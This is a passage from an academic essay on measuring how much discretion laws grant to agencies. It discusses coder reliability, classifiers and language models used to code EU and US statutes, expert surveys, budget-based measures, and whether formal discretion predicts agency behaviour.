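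This kind of checking catches slips, such as an overlooked reporting requirement, but it doesn't show whether another team using the same coding rules would produce the same data. If the first two coders had disagreed about a fifth of the constraints and Epstein and O'Halloran had settled every case, the finished data would look as consistent as if the coders had hardly disagreed. Those codings would then reflect Epstein and O'Halloran's personal reading. They also knew which theory the data would test, and a law's date told them whether government was divided. There is no sign that this influenced them, but the agreement rate from the independent round would show how many decisions it could have influenced.

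Both coders read the same summaries, so even perfect agreement wouldn't have revealed what the summaries left out. Clouser McCann and Shipan found delegations in the full text of laws that score zero when coded from the summaries. In *Where Is Presidential Power?*, Lowande and Shipan (2021) point out that coding from summaries also assumes the editors described delegation consistently over the years. They think this is unlikely, because the summaries became shorter while Congress moved towards long bills on many subjects.

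Shorter summaries would probably mention fewer constraints, which would make later laws look less constrained than they were. Epstein and O'Halloran found that constraints increased over time, so this bias would have hidden part of the increase instead of creating it. The effect on the delegation ratio is harder to guess, since an editor short of space could cut either delegating provisions or precise ones.

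### Agreement on rare constraints

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of laws on which two coders agree, but it is misleading for rare constraints. Suppose two coders check 100 laws for direct oversight, such as an outside audit. Each marks seven laws, but only three of those are the same. The coders still agree on 92% of the laws, mostly because there are 89 that neither marked.

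| | Second coder marks it | Second coder doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder marks it | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| First coder doesn't | 4 | 89 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The coders agree on 92 laws, but 89 of those are laws that neither coder marked. Two coders who each picked seven laws at random would agree almost as often, about 87 percent of the time. Both would mark a given law 0.5 percent of the time (0.07 × 0.07), and both would leave it unmarked 86.5 percent of the time (0.93 × 0.93).

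Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.39. If the coders had also agreed about rulemaking requirements on 92 laws, but each had marked 79, chance agreement would have been only 67 percent and kappa would have been 0.76.

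The kappa is low because both coders marked only three of the 11 laws that at least one of them marked for direct oversight. A researcher interested in outside audits would therefore study mostly different laws depending on whose coding they used.

Kappa can be low even when coders are careful, because the constraint they are looking for is rare. If two coders each spot 90 percent of the real cases of a constraint and wrongly mark 5 percent of the other laws, their kappa will be about 0.72 when half of all laws contain the constraint, but about 0.48 when only 7 percent do. It falls because false marks make up a much larger share of all the marks when the constraint is rare. It is therefore best to report kappa for each kind of constraint, along with how common that kind is.

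Small error rates also add up across a checklist. If a coder judges each of the twelve kinds of constraint on the EU list correctly 95 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the coder will make at least one mistake on nearly half of all laws. Each mistake moves the constraint ratio by 1/12, or about 0.08. For example, wrongly adding a fourth kind of constraint to a law that has three raises its constraint ratio from 0.25 to 0.33. If the law's delegation ratio is 0.40, its discretion index falls from 0.30 to 0.27.

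Mistakes of this size matter a lot when comparing two laws. They would bias the estimated effect of divided government only if they followed a pattern, such as coders overcounting constraints mainly in laws passed under divided government.

### Training a classifier on hand-coded laws

Software can apply one coding procedure to thousands of laws, but someone has to supply it. In *Understanding Delegation Through Machine Learning*, Anastasopoulos and Bertelli (2019) used Franchino's hand coding of 158 European laws to train classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. They then applied the classifiers to all EU directives and regulations from 1958 to 2017.

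*Supplementary Materials for Understanding delegation through machine learning* describes how Anastasopoulos and Bertelli did this. They split the 158 laws into 8,417 provisions and labelled each using Franchino's scheme. They then reduced the provisions to single words and two-word phrases and dropped the rarest, which left 1,278 terms. Each classifier is a series of decision trees that check whether a provision contains particular terms, such as "member state". The program adds each tree to reduce the errors that remain. They held back 10 percent of the provisions to test the delegation classifiers and 30 percent to test the constraint classifiers.

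Two measures of success matter here. Precision is the share of flagged provisions that really belong to the category, and recall is the share of provisions in the category that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The boosted trees detected delegation better than four other common methods did:

| Method | F1, delegation to the Commission | F1, delegation to member states |
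|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Random forests | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Support vector machines | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.17 | 0.45 |

Constraints are much rarer than delegations, so percentage agreement is misleading here too. Only 11 of the 8,417 provisions let another executive body overrule a member state. The support vector machine was 99.9 percent accurate on this category but missed every real case, for a recall of 0. Naive Bayes flagged almost every provision, which gave it perfect recall but an accuracy of 0.1 percent. The supplement therefore advises against relying on accuracy. F1 scores are also unreliable for such rare categories, because the 30 percent of provisions used for testing would include only about three of the 11.

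Anastasopoulos and Bertelli conclude that their method accurately generates the same measures as the original study. As a check on validity, they trained on only 10 percent of the hand-coded provisions and still replicated one of the study's important findings. This is good evidence that the software can imitate Franchino's coding well enough for some purposes, but not that the coding was right, because a classifier trained on a person's labels also learns any consistent mistakes in them. Bocconi University's *Machine learning helps us understand legislative texts* makes the similar point that the approach can't entirely replace human labour, because the algorithm first has to learn a qualified researcher's technique.

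Lowande and Shipan object that the method still depends on hand-coded summaries by third parties. That criticism applies to the American data, but the European provisions came from the laws themselves.

Classification errors also accumulate when provisions are combined into a score for the whole law. A law counts as containing a kind of constraint if the classifier finds that kind even once. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one provision in 200, and its mistakes are independent. Among laws that don't contain the constraint, it would wrongly find it in 22 percent of those with 50 provisions and 92 percent of those with 500. Long laws would then get higher constraint ratios from classifier error alone. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli also scored whole articles in the larger collection of laws, although they had trained the classifiers on smaller provisions. A longer passage is more likely to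 contain a term that the classifier associates with a constraint.

Errors in the other direction are certain for some laws. Only eight of the twelve kinds of constraint on each executive had enough examples to train classifiers, so the estimated constraint ratio can't exceed 8/12. According to the supplement, the omitted kinds should make little difference because they are so rare. That is probably true of averages, but a law that contains one of them gets a ratio 0.08 too low.

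### Why most of the constraint classifiers did poorly

In their 2023 article, Franchino and colleagues reassessed the sixteen constraint classifiers and treated an F1 score above 0.5 as acceptable. Five performed well, three for constraints on the Commission and two for constraints on national authorities. Another three were middling at best, and the remaining eight were poor.

One cause is that some constraints are worded similarly, such as those where another executive body must act and those where it may act. A classifier trained to find the first kind also flags the second. Telling the two apart takes legal knowledge that word patterns may not contain.

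The opposite problem affects rulemaking requirements, which include detailed rules on almost any subject. A rule about nurses' training hours shares little vocabulary with a rule about bank reserves, so training a classifier on one doesn't help it recognise the other. More examples don't necessarily solve this. The training data contained 705 provisions with rulemaking requirements for member states, far more than for any other constraint, yet none of the four alternative methods in the supplement got an F1 score above 0.30.

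Public hearings, by contrast, appear in only 22 provisions on the Commission, but the wording is consistent and distinctive. The boosted-tree classifier found every hearing requirement in the test data, and about seven in ten of its flags were correct. Those figures imply an F1 score of about 0.82. The test data would have contained only about seven real cases, so the perfect recall may be partly luck.

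A classifier that relies on word frequencies can also misidentify which executive a clause constrains. One clause in a 1962 regulation required the Commission to consult a member state's authorities before taking certain decisions. Another required member states to consult the Commission before taking "the necessary measures". Both contain the words "Commission", "Member State" and "consultation", but they constrain different executives.

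Franchino and colleagues also blame the small number of examples, and the way the software prepared the text may have made this worse. The 99 percent threshold for dropping rare terms seems to mean that a term had to appear in about 84 provisions to be kept. Most kinds of constraint appear in fewer provisions than that. The software would therefore have discarded any phrase used only for one of those constraints before training began, even though such a phrase would be the best clue to that constraint.

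### Rules based on grammar

Franchino and colleagues propose a method that uses the structure of each sentence. A parser identifies the subject, verb and object. Two trained models then label the institutions, such as the Commission or a member state, and sort the verbs into types such as informing, permitting and delegating. Finally, hand-written rules determine whether the combination is a constraint.

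Under these rules, "the Commission shall inform the Member States" is a constraint, because "shall" goes with a verb of informing. A provision that the Commission "shall apply" a measure would be a grant of power. Vannoni and colleagues' parser doesn't make this distinction.

Franchino and colleagues compared their method with Anastasopoulos and Bertelli's classifiers on the 276 laws that Migliorati had coded by hand. The table shows the correlation between the number of constraints each method found in a law and the number Migliorati found.

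| Constraints on | Trained classifiers | Grammar-based rules |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| National authorities | 0.47 | 0.64 |

These correlations look less impressive beside a much cruder method, counting a law's major provisions. Across all the laws that Franchino and Migliorati coded, that count alone has a correlation of 0.16 with the number of constraints on the Commission and 0.44 with the number on national authorities. The comparison is rough because it includes Franchino's older laws. Still, for national authorities, the trained classifiers seem to have done little better than a count of provisions would, while the grammar-based rules did clearly better.

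The test somewhat favours the grammar-based rules. The classifiers learned from laws passed by 1993, and many of the test laws were newer. Franchino and colleagues also based their rules partly on patterns in Migliorati's coding, which was the benchmark. But the age of the training data is a real weakness of the classifiers, since Anastasopoulos and Bertelli applied them to laws up to 2017.

The grammar-based rules also overcounted constraints, especially on member states. Many sentences begin "Member States shall", but Migliorati counted them as constraints only when detailed rules followed. General rules of grammar can't determine how much detail is enough. From 2005 onwards, the software's count of constraints on member states rose while the hand-coded count stayed fairly flat, so a study of recent trends could reach different conclusions depending on the method.

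A correlation of 0.64 is hard to judge without knowing how well two people would agree. If the hand-coded counts contain random errors, even a perfect machine's counts will differ from them. For instance, if two people's independent counts had a correlation of 0.70, the expected correlation between either person's counts and the truth would be about 0.84 (the square root of 0.70). A machine's score of 0.64 would then be closer to the best possible result than it first appears, because that result would be about 0.84 rather than 1.

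In their 2026 article, Franchino and colleagues applied a grammar-based method to 9,319 EU laws from 1958 to 2019, which contain more than 600,000 sentences. They report that it performs very well against human annotation and better than transformer models, a type of neural network that takes a word's context into account. This is a stronger result than the earlier correlations. But people who annotate sentences for a project usually follow its definitions, so agreement with them doesn't show that the method can reproduce the judgments of someone who coded whole laws years before.

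One advantage of hand-written rules is that a critic can read them. If someone thinks that a duty to inform the member states doesn't really limit the Commission, they can change the rule that counts it as a limit and run the analysis again. It is much harder to find and change one assumption inside a neural network.

### Language models as coders

A researcher can describe the categories to a large language model in ordinary English and ask for a label, without supplying thousands of labelled provisions. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2025) tried using these models to estimate delegation, including in landmark American laws.

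*Introduction to the Nondelegation Project* (McLaughlin and Scacchi, 2025) compares how several language models coded the statutes behind federal regulations. The models judged whether each statute delegated in general or specific terms, and how closely the resulting regulation matched it. According to a post on the legal blog Notice & Comment, the Code of Federal Regulations runs to more than 190,000 pages in 245 volumes, so people could hardly have done this by hand.

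The project classified 37 percent of more than 56,000 delegations as general, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *A database to track the administrative state like never before*. The foundation is an advocacy group that offers the database to lawyers and members of Congress who want to challenge broad delegations. This makes the error rate important, but it isn't a reason to reject the figure.

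If the model mislabelled 10 percent of the general delegations and 10 percent of the specific ones, a reported share of 37 percent would imply a true share of about 34 percent. If it mislabelled 20 percent of each, the true share would be about 28 percent. Having 56,000 cases doesn't correct this bias, because it affects all of them.

A single label can also change the result a lot. The most-cited general delegation, a section on the Treasury Department, has almost 4,000 citations. If the total counts each citation separately, that section accounts for about 7 of the 37 percentage points.

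The labels also measure something narrower than discretion, because they leave out constraints. A model would have to code constraints too before anyone could calculate a discretion index from its answers.

Agreement between several models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately. Models learn from much of the same text, so they may share a misunderstanding of a legal phrase. A single model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

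A better test would use laws that several people had coded independently from the full text. For each kind of constraint, the researcher could compare how closely the model agrees with those people to how closely they agree with each other. The researcher could also reword the instructions and run the test again. If the scores changed substantially, they would depend partly on the prompt, much as hand-coded scores depend on the coding rules. Later models would need their own tests, because results for one model don't carry over to its successors.

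### Asking experts instead

Lowande and Shipan surveyed scholars instead of coding laws. They asked how much discretion American presidents have in 54 policy areas. Of the 173 people they invited, 128 completed the survey, most of them political scientists or legal scholars.

Each expert saw twenty random pairs of policy areas, such as national parks and broadcasting regulation, and chose the one in which presidents have more freedom to change policy without Congress. Choosing between two areas is easier than rating each on a scale, and it avoids the problem that one person's "high" may be another's "moderate". Lowande and Shipan then estimated a discretion score, d, for each area. The probability that expert k chooses area j over area i is

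P = exp(q(dⱼ − dᵢ)) / (1 + exp(q(dⱼ − dᵢ)))

where q is the quality of expert k's judgments. If the areas' scores differ by 1, an expert with a q of 1 will choose the higher-scoring area 73 percent of the time. An expert with a q of 2 will choose it 88 percent of the time, and one with a q of 0 might as well toss a coin.

The survey produced 2,560 comparisons, fewer than two for each possible pair of policy areas, but each area appeared about 95 times. That was enough to estimate the scores and their uncertainty, which Epstein and O'Halloran's index doesn't show. Trade, immigration, intelligence and defence scored high, while abortion, gun control and monetary policy scored low. Lowande and Shipan got very similar results when they excluded the political scientists, who might have been repeating their own field's theories.

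But in this model, "quality" largely means agreement with other experts. An expert who correctly rejects a common belief gets a low q, so their answers count for less. The method therefore can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares. For example, experts might rate presidents as having wide discretion over trade because they remember many presidential orders about it, even if the legal authority behind those orders was doubtful.

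The survey is also unsuitable for many of the questions political scientists wanted the index to answer. It gives one score per policy area for the period from Bill Clinton's presidency to Donald Trump's, so it can't show whether a particular law granted more discretion or whether Congress granted less under divided government. Its advantage is that experts can consider court rulings, budgets and the Constitution, which a score based on one law's text leaves out.

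Lowande and Shipan found that their survey scores were unrelated to existing measures of agency discretion. They don't regard this as a failure of either the survey or the measures, because the president and an agency can gain freedom at each other's expense. For example, a law that requires presidential approval for an agency's rules lowers the agency's score on Epstein and O'Halloran's index but gives the president more power over policy. The survey therefore can't be used to check the index.

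The same method could provide such a check if experts compared laws instead of policy areas. They could read two statutes and judge which left the agency more freedom, without using a checklist or adding up a score. It would be especially useful to compare two laws with the same index score, such as one that requires a vote of Congress and one that requires a report. If experts consistently said that the law requiring a report left the agency more freedom, their answers would help show how much more the vote should count.

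## Whether the written law predicts what agencies do

Even if coders agreed on every clause of a law, its score would predict an agency's behaviour only if the law contained most of the limits on that agency, and it often contains just a few. American agencies must also follow general procedural statutes, annual spending bills, court rulings and the wishes of their presidential appointees, and they are limited by their staff and money.

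### Constraints outside the coded law

Since 1946, the Administrative Procedure Act has required most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. Epstein and O'Halloran count only requirements that go beyond this act, so an agency may have to follow a long procedure under a law they code as having no rulemaking constraint. From the 1970s, courts interpreted the act as requiring agencies to explain new rules much more fully, so a law passed in 1950 probably constrained its agency more in 1985 than when Congress wrote it.

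Courts can change the effect of many statutes at once. Under a doctrine from 1984, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to find the best reading themselves. A coder would still mark the same vague clauses as delegations, but many of those clauses now give the agency less discretion.

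Appointments matter at least as much. In 2015 a Democratic majority on the Federal Communications Commission adopted net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. A Republican majority repealed the rules in 2017, a Democratic majority restored them in 2024, and a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike them down in January 2025. The statute hardly changed over that period. A high discretion score would have been a fair sign that large policy swings were possible, but not of their direction or timing.

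An agency's capacity can change while its own statute stays the same. The Revenue and Expenditure Control Act of 1968 capped federal civilian employment at its level on 30 June 1966, and an agency that lost staff under the cap could do less with the powers it already had. Bolton and Thrower point out that the act also let the director of the Bureau of the Budget move vacancies between agencies for reasons such as making the government more efficient. This gave the director considerable power over other agencies, yet the act scores 0 on Epstein and O'Halloran's index.

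Spending bills are probably the largest omission. In *Taking Appropriations Seriously*, Metzger (2021) treats appropriations as central to the administrative state because the executive branch can't act without them. Metzger adds that party conflict has blocked much other legislation, so politicians increasingly use must-pass funding bills to advance their policies. One common device is the limitation rider, which forbids an agency to spend money on a particular task, such as writing regulations on one subject. A rider can suspend a power for a year without changing the statute that granted it.

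### Measuring discretion with budgets

Bolton and Thrower turn this omission into a measure. For each agency and year, they calculate

discretion = new budget authority / pages of instructions

Delegation is measured by budget authority, which is permission to commit money, in millions of 2009 dollars. Constraint is measured by the number of pages of instructions in the report that the House or Senate appropriations committee publishes with its spending bill. An agency with $2 billion and ten pages of instructions would score 200 (2,000 divided by 10).

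The committee reports aren't law, but agencies generally follow them. An agency that ignores a report has to ask the same committee for money the next year, and the committee can respond by cutting its budget or writing stricter terms into the statute. In its report on the 1961 appropriation for Latin America, the Senate committee asked for an account of the loans twice a year. This reporting requirement is missing from Epstein and O'Halloran's data.

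The data cover 1980 to 2013 and give up to 3,769 observations, with separate observations for the House and the Senate. The typical agency received about $134 million per page. Because Congress funds agencies every year, the measure can show an agency losing freedom as well as gaining it, which a score for a single law can't. The measure leaves out spending that doesn't need an annual appropriation, such as Medicare, and agencies that rely on fees, such as the Federal Communications Commission.

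A chamber of Congress gave agencies less discretion when the president's opponents controlled it. Bolton and Thrower describe the drop as between 19 and 28 percent, but they measured discretion in logarithms, and converting their four estimates correctly gives 16 to 24 percent. The three estimates that compare each agency with itself over time are all 16 or 17 percent. Epstein and O'Halloran had found a similar pattern for major laws, so two quite different measures show Congress giving less discretion to an executive it opposes.

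It is less clear why measured discretion is lower when a chamber is hostile. The chamber could be writing more instructions or providing less money. If a House majority that wanted lower spending cut every agency's budget by 16 percent and left its reports the same length, measured discretion would fall by 16 percent, even though agencies faced no new limits on how they used the remaining money. The regressions combine money and pages in one outcome, so they can't separate these explanations.

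The measure also gives higher scores to large agencies. In Bolton and Thrower's data, a budget 1 percent larger goes with a report only 0.4 percent longer. An agency with twice the budget would therefore tend to have about 32 percent more pages of instructions and a score about 52 percent higher. Some of that difference may be real freedom, but some of it comes from the price of equipment such as aircraft carriers. The same doubt applies to their finding that discretion rises by 2 or 3 percent with each doubling of American combat deaths. Wars are expensive, and a larger budget raises the score even if Congress has already decided what to buy.

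Two coders' figures had a correlation of 0.98, but dollars and pages are easy to count, so this is little evidence of validity.

The executive doesn't always follow spending law. In 2019 Congress provided $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, much less than President Trump wanted, and the administration moved billions more from military accounts, citing powers in other statutes. A coder reading the border appropriation would have recorded a firm spending limit. More recently, the dispute has been about underspending. *Trump Is Usurping Congress's Power of the Purse* (Sandy 2025) describes how the second Trump administration used unapproved cancellations and other tools to withhold money from the purposes Congress had enacted. Earlier presidents did this too, on a smaller scale. According to the Niskanen Center's *Who now directs spending*, they found ways to avoid spending money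 they had never requested, even after Congress passed laws against the practice.

Bolton and Thrower's formula doesn't measure an agency's freedom not to spend. Two agencies with the same budget and the same number of pages get the same score, even if one must spend every dollar and the other can let half of it lapse. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes how judges tolerated very broad delegations and often couldn't review spending decisions at all, though recent lawsuits have led lower courts to abandon this hands-off approach. If that continues, the same spending clause will constrain an agency more in 2027 than it did in 2017.

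Bolton and Thrower still measure what Congress wrote, but in committee reports instead of statutes. They leave the question of how officials respond to more or less discretion to future research.

### Discretion and compliance in the European Union

The largest body of evidence on how governments respond comes from EU directives. A directive sets an aim and a deadline, and each member state must transpose it by passing national rules that achieve the aim. Researchers can record how much discretion a directive leaves, then check whether governments transposed it correctly and on time.

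In *Time to Comply*, Thomson (2007) tested possible causes of delay in complying with six EU labour market directives. Earlier researchers had tested such causes one at a time, but Thomson tested them together. Governments complied sooner with directives that gave them more discretion, and were less likely to comply on time when a directive clashed with their existing laws. Opposition to a directive in the Council wasn't directly linked to delay, but governments tended to oppose directives that clashed with their laws.

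In all 27 member states, Steunenberg and Toshkov (2009) followed four directives that they expected to cause trouble. They used Cox regression, which estimates how a factor changes the chance that a state still working on a directive will finish in the next short period. Discretion and the fit with existing law helped explain how long states took. Surprisingly, states with more effective governments took longer.

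A government can pass a law on time but get its content wrong, so Zhelyazkova (2013) examined whether 15 member states had correctly transposed 136 individual provisions. Governments with reasons to deviate from a provision were likely to do so, but they also used their leeway to comply.

The effect of discretion seems to vary. Toshkov, Yordanova and Zhelyazkova (2013), in *Strategic Incentives, Discretion and the Implementation of EU Directives*, built a model in which discretion makes timely transposition more likely late in a government's term but matters much less early on. Data on all directives due between 2004 and 2010 broadly supported the model. Kaeding (2008), in *Lost in Translation or Full Steam Ahead*, found that almost 70 percent of the national measures for EU transport directives had caused problems, and named discretion as one of several influences. Angelova, Dannwolf and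 Koenig (2012) note that reviews of the wider literature sometimes contradict each other, and cite one that concluded that only administrative capability had support in most of the statistical studies.

On balance, a directive's text helps predict compliance, but this is weaker support for the index than it seems. Discretion and compliance are linked almost by definition, because a government with more permitted options is more likely to be using one of them already. Suppose five countries give workers 15, 18, 20, 22 and 25 days of paid leave. A directive that requires exactly 20 days forces four of them to change their laws, while all five already comply with one that allows anything from 15 to 25.

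Predictive validity requires that governments with more formal freedom use more of it. A better test would check whether the national rules that carry out high-scoring directives vary more from country to country than the rules that carry out low-scoring ones, after allowing for how much they varied beforehand. In the leave example, all five countries comply fully with the looser directive, and their rules differ as much as they did before it.

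### Formal and actual freedom

Gastinger and Heldt score practice as well as text. They think software can now calculate the European Commission's formal discretion, which they call designed discretion, accurately enough for all EU legislation. This is optimistic, since most of the constraint classifiers performed poorly. They conclude that researchers should prioritize the Commission's actual discretion, and they use the index to guide that research.

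Their example is the EU's Development Cooperation Instrument, a development aid regulation that let the European Parliament and the Council revoke some of the Commission's powers. A researcher scoring formal discretion records that the right to revoke exists, while one scoring actual discretion has to find out what effect the right had in practice, perhaps by reading correspondence or interviewing officials. Each delegation and constraint in the text is a specific point to investigate, and the result is a number that other researchers can compare across policies and years.

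The approach makes case studies more systematic, but a score built on the index still uses the index's formula. If a right to revoke deterred the Commission from half of its options while a reporting duty took only an afternoon to meet, a formula with equal weights would still count the two equally. It is also unclear what to record for a right that nobody has used.

Research on regulators also separates text from practice. Hanretty and Koop's *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* defines political independence as how far a regulator makes its daily decisions without interference from politicians or regard for what they want. Formal independence is the part of this found in the legal instruments that govern the regulator. It differs from the breadth of a regulator's powers, since a regulator with broad powers may still have to take orders from politicians.

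Hanretty and Koop surveyed 502 regulators around the world about their legal rules, and 175 provided data. They compared the answers from 20 European competition authorities with the statutes and found good agreement (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They then fitted a latent-variable model to estimate how strongly each rule reflects formal independence.

Hanretty and Koop found that regulators with heavier duties to report to the legislature tended to have more formal independence on the other items. Legislators may well ask for more reports from regulators they otherwise leave free. Reporting duties may still restrict a regulator a little, but a researcher who counted them on a checklist of constraints as a sign of a restrictive law would often be wrong. Hanretty and Koop dropped reporting and three other items from their measure.

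In 2007 the political scientist Martino Maggetti compared the formal independence of regulators in Western Europe with their independence in practice. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Some regulators were more independent than their statutes implied, and others less.

Maggetti's finding means we can't infer a regulator's actual independence from its statute alone, though people are often tempted to use an index that way. A statute could still make independence more likely without guaranteeing it, just as smoking makes lung cancer far more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

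### Tight laws for distrusted agencies

Legislators don't impose constraints at random, so agencies under tight laws could easily depart more often from what legislators want than agencies under loose laws do, even if the constraints work. Comparing how often the two groups depart could therefore be a misleading test of an index.

Bolton and Thrower's results suggest that trust matters a good deal, since a chamber controlled by the president's opponents seems to have given less discretion mainly to the agencies it had most reason to distrust. Bolton and Thrower estimate that discretion was 22 percent lower under such a chamber for agencies firmly under the president's control, such as the Department of Labor. Party control made practically no difference for the agencies best protected from the president.

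Something similar happens in the EU. Ershova, Yordanova and Khokhlova (2023) argue in *Constraining the European Commission to please the public* that legislators limit the Commission's discretion when the public is sceptical and the policy is contested. Migliorati found that the Commission had more discretion relative to national officials when conflict in the Council was greater. These studies concern different kinds of conflict, but in both, discretion depends on politics that could also affect how well a law works.

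To see how much this can distort a comparison, suppose Congress trusts 100 agencies and distrusts another 100. Under a loose law, a trusted agency departs from Congress's wishes in 10 percent of its decisions and a distrusted agency in 50 percent. A tight law halves both rates. Congress gives tight laws to 90 of the distrusted agencies but only 10 of the trusted ones.

| | Departures under loose laws | Departures under tight laws |
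|---|---|---|
| Trusted agencies | 10% (90 agencies) | 5% (10 agencies) |
| Distrusted agencies | 50% (10 agencies) | 25% (90 agencies) |
| All agencies | 14% | 23% |

The constraints cut departures in half for every agency that has them, yet the average departure rate is higher under tight laws. The average is (90 × 10 + 10 × 50) / 100, or 14 percent, for loose laws and (10 × 5 + 90 × 25) / 100, or 23 percent, for tight laws. A researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude that constraints provoke disobedience, or that the index is measuring the wrong thing.

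The score would still predict behaviour somewhat in this example, because a tight law is a sign that trouble is more likely. But loosening the laws to improve behaviour would be a mistake. If Congress did that for all 100 distrusted agencies, their average departures would rise from 27.5 to 50 percent.

*Delegating legislative powers to the European Commission* (Yordanova and Zhelyazkova, 2024) describes a real case much like this. Since 2009, EU legislators have been able to let the Commission make detailed rules through either implementing acts or delegated acts. Committees of national experts examine and vote on the Commission's draft of an implementing act. Delegated acts have no such committee, and the Council and the Parliament can only veto the finished act or withdraw the power, so the Commission has more formal freedom with delegated acts.

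National governments were more likely to be late in carrying out implementing acts than delegated acts, even though they have more control over implementing acts. Yordanova and Zhelyazkova examined 84 directives of both types from 2009 to 2016, and counted a government as late if it missed the deadline by at least six weeks. The average predicted chance of delay was 27 percent for implementing acts and 11 percent for delegated acts. If control had produced rules that governments could accept, they should have been quicker to carry out the implementing acts.

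Yordanova and Zhelyazkova attribute this to selection, arguing that governments refuse to allow delegated acts on controversial subjects. Consistent with this explanation, the chance of delay for implementing acts rose from 16 percent for a government with policy views closest to the Commission's to 68 percent for one with views furthest away. For delegated acts, it stayed low regardless of the distance between their views.

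They also used the directives' titles, since earlier research had found that acts with long titles full of numbers tend to be uncontroversial. Titles averaged 48 words for delegated acts and 24 for implementing acts. Once the model included title length, the difference in delay was no longer significant. This fits their explanation, but it's weaker evidence than the pattern of disagreement. A delegated act that changes one technical entry in an older law will often name that entry in its title, so title length may do little more than identify which acts are delegated. In that case, including it would remove the difference whatever the cause.

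In addition, the committees restrain the Commission, whereas national governments were responsible for the delays. The study therefore shows that legislators keep tighter control over subjects where trouble is likely, not that a tightly controlled Commission disobeys.

Selection could also bias the studies of directives and compliance. If governments win extra discretion in the directives that suit them least, those directives will cause more delay for other reasons, and the benefit of discretion will look smaller than it is. The benefit will look larger than it is if the Council grants discretion mainly on harmless subjects.

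Bolton and Thrower follow the same agency over time in three of their four estimates, which removes permanent differences in Congress's trust in the agency. This doesn't help when trust and the constraints change together, as they do when the president's opponents win an election. Researchers need constraints that change for reasons unrelated to trust, as they did when *INS v. Chadha* ended legislative vetoes regardless of how much Congress trusted each agency. If the vetoes had been restraining agencies, the agencies subject to them should have changed their behaviour after the ruling more than other agencies did.

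### Control that leaves no trace

Even a perfect record of an agency's actions may not show whether anybody controls it. Suppose one agency avoids certain decisions because it knows they would anger the committee in charge of its budget, so the committee has no reason to hold hearings or cut funds. A second agency has been forgotten by its committee but happens to prefer the same decisions the first one makes. The two agencies' records are identical, although the first agency is tightly controlled and the second is free.

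Political scientists call this problem observational equivalence, and Weingast and Moran raised it about Congress. It prevents researchers from measuring actual discretion by counting how often legislators use their powers, since legislators never have to carry out a threat that works perfectly.

The Council's veto over delegated acts is an example. Yordanova and Zhelyazkova cite researchers who argue that because the Council almost never uses its veto, the Commission has less reason to satisfy every government. But they also note that the possibility of a veto may discourage the Commission from straying. Vetoes would be rare in either case, so someone scoring the Commission's actual discretion could defend treating the veto as a severe constraint or as no constraint at all.

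One way to tell whether supervisors control an agency or have forgotten it is to check whether the agency changes course when their views change, even if nobody issues an order. Weingast and Moran tested this on the Federal Trade Commission and found that the mix of cases it brought shifted with the views of the senators on the subcommittee that oversaw it. This is evidence of control, but it isn't conclusive, because a change in public opinion might have both led to different senators being elected and influenced the commission's staff.

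Gastinger and Adriaensen (2019), in *Of Principal(s') Interest?*, suggest using the principals' interest in a decision, or how much the people in charge care about it, as a proxy for the Commission's discretion. They apply it to separate parts of the trade talks between the EU and the United States. An official who expects close attention to one subject and none to another will be careful only about the first, so the proxy accounts for anticipated scrutiny without requiring anyone to observe a threat. It can also vary within a single grant of authority, to which the index gives only one score.

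Governments' interest in a subject is an imperfect guide to how much freedom the Commission has, because they may follow the subject closely when they like the Commission's position and want it to go further. Their attention would then not reduce the Commission's freedom. The proxy would be more convincing if combined with evidence of what the governments wanted.

When an agency anticipates how its overseers will react, an accurate index can appear to fail a test against behaviour. Suppose a law delegates broadly with hardly any constraints, but the agency acts only on safe, minor matters because it fears its budget committee. Someone who expected bold action from the law's high score would count this case against the index, though the index may have described the statute accurately and left out only the committee's influence.

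### Whether behaviour is the right test

Defenders of the indices can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that an index is meant to measure what legislators wrote or wanted, so it shouldn't be judged by how well it predicts what agencies later did.

Hanretty and Koop add a stronger argument. To test whether formal independence produces actual independence, or whether national legal traditions matter more, researchers need a measure of formal independence that doesn't already depend on how regulators behave. If they adjusted the weights until the scores matched behaviour, they would find that the law predicts behaviour whether or not it had any effect. The same applies to measures of discretion. On this view, a weak link between scores and conduct is a discovery about government that the index made possible.

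The reply holds for claims about the texts themselves, such as Epstein and O'Halloran's finding that Congress kept delegating a similar share of its decisions while adding constraints, and for most research on why legislators delegate. Hanretty and Koop call passing a statute the ultimate act in delegating power, and anyone who wants to explain that act has good reason to measure the statute. If Congress writes tighter laws under divided government, that is a fact about Congress even if agencies ignore every constraint. Selection by distrust isn't a problem for this research either, because the theory predicts it.

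But a defender has to choose whether the measure captures legislators' intent or the agency's formal freedom. The instructions in an appropriations committee's report show what legislators wanted but aren't law, so they belong only in a measure of intent. Limitation riders cause a similar difficulty, because a Congress that expects to restrict an agency through next year's spending bill may see no need to write constraints into the original statute. A loose statute would then be accurate evidence of the agency's formal freedom under that statute but poor evidence that legislators were content to leave the agency alone.

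Defenders of an index also give up several claims that people often want to make with it. They can't use low scores to show that elected officials control the bureaucracy, which was the real subject of the argument with Lowi. They also can't assume that an agency will stay within a tight law or act boldly under a loose one.

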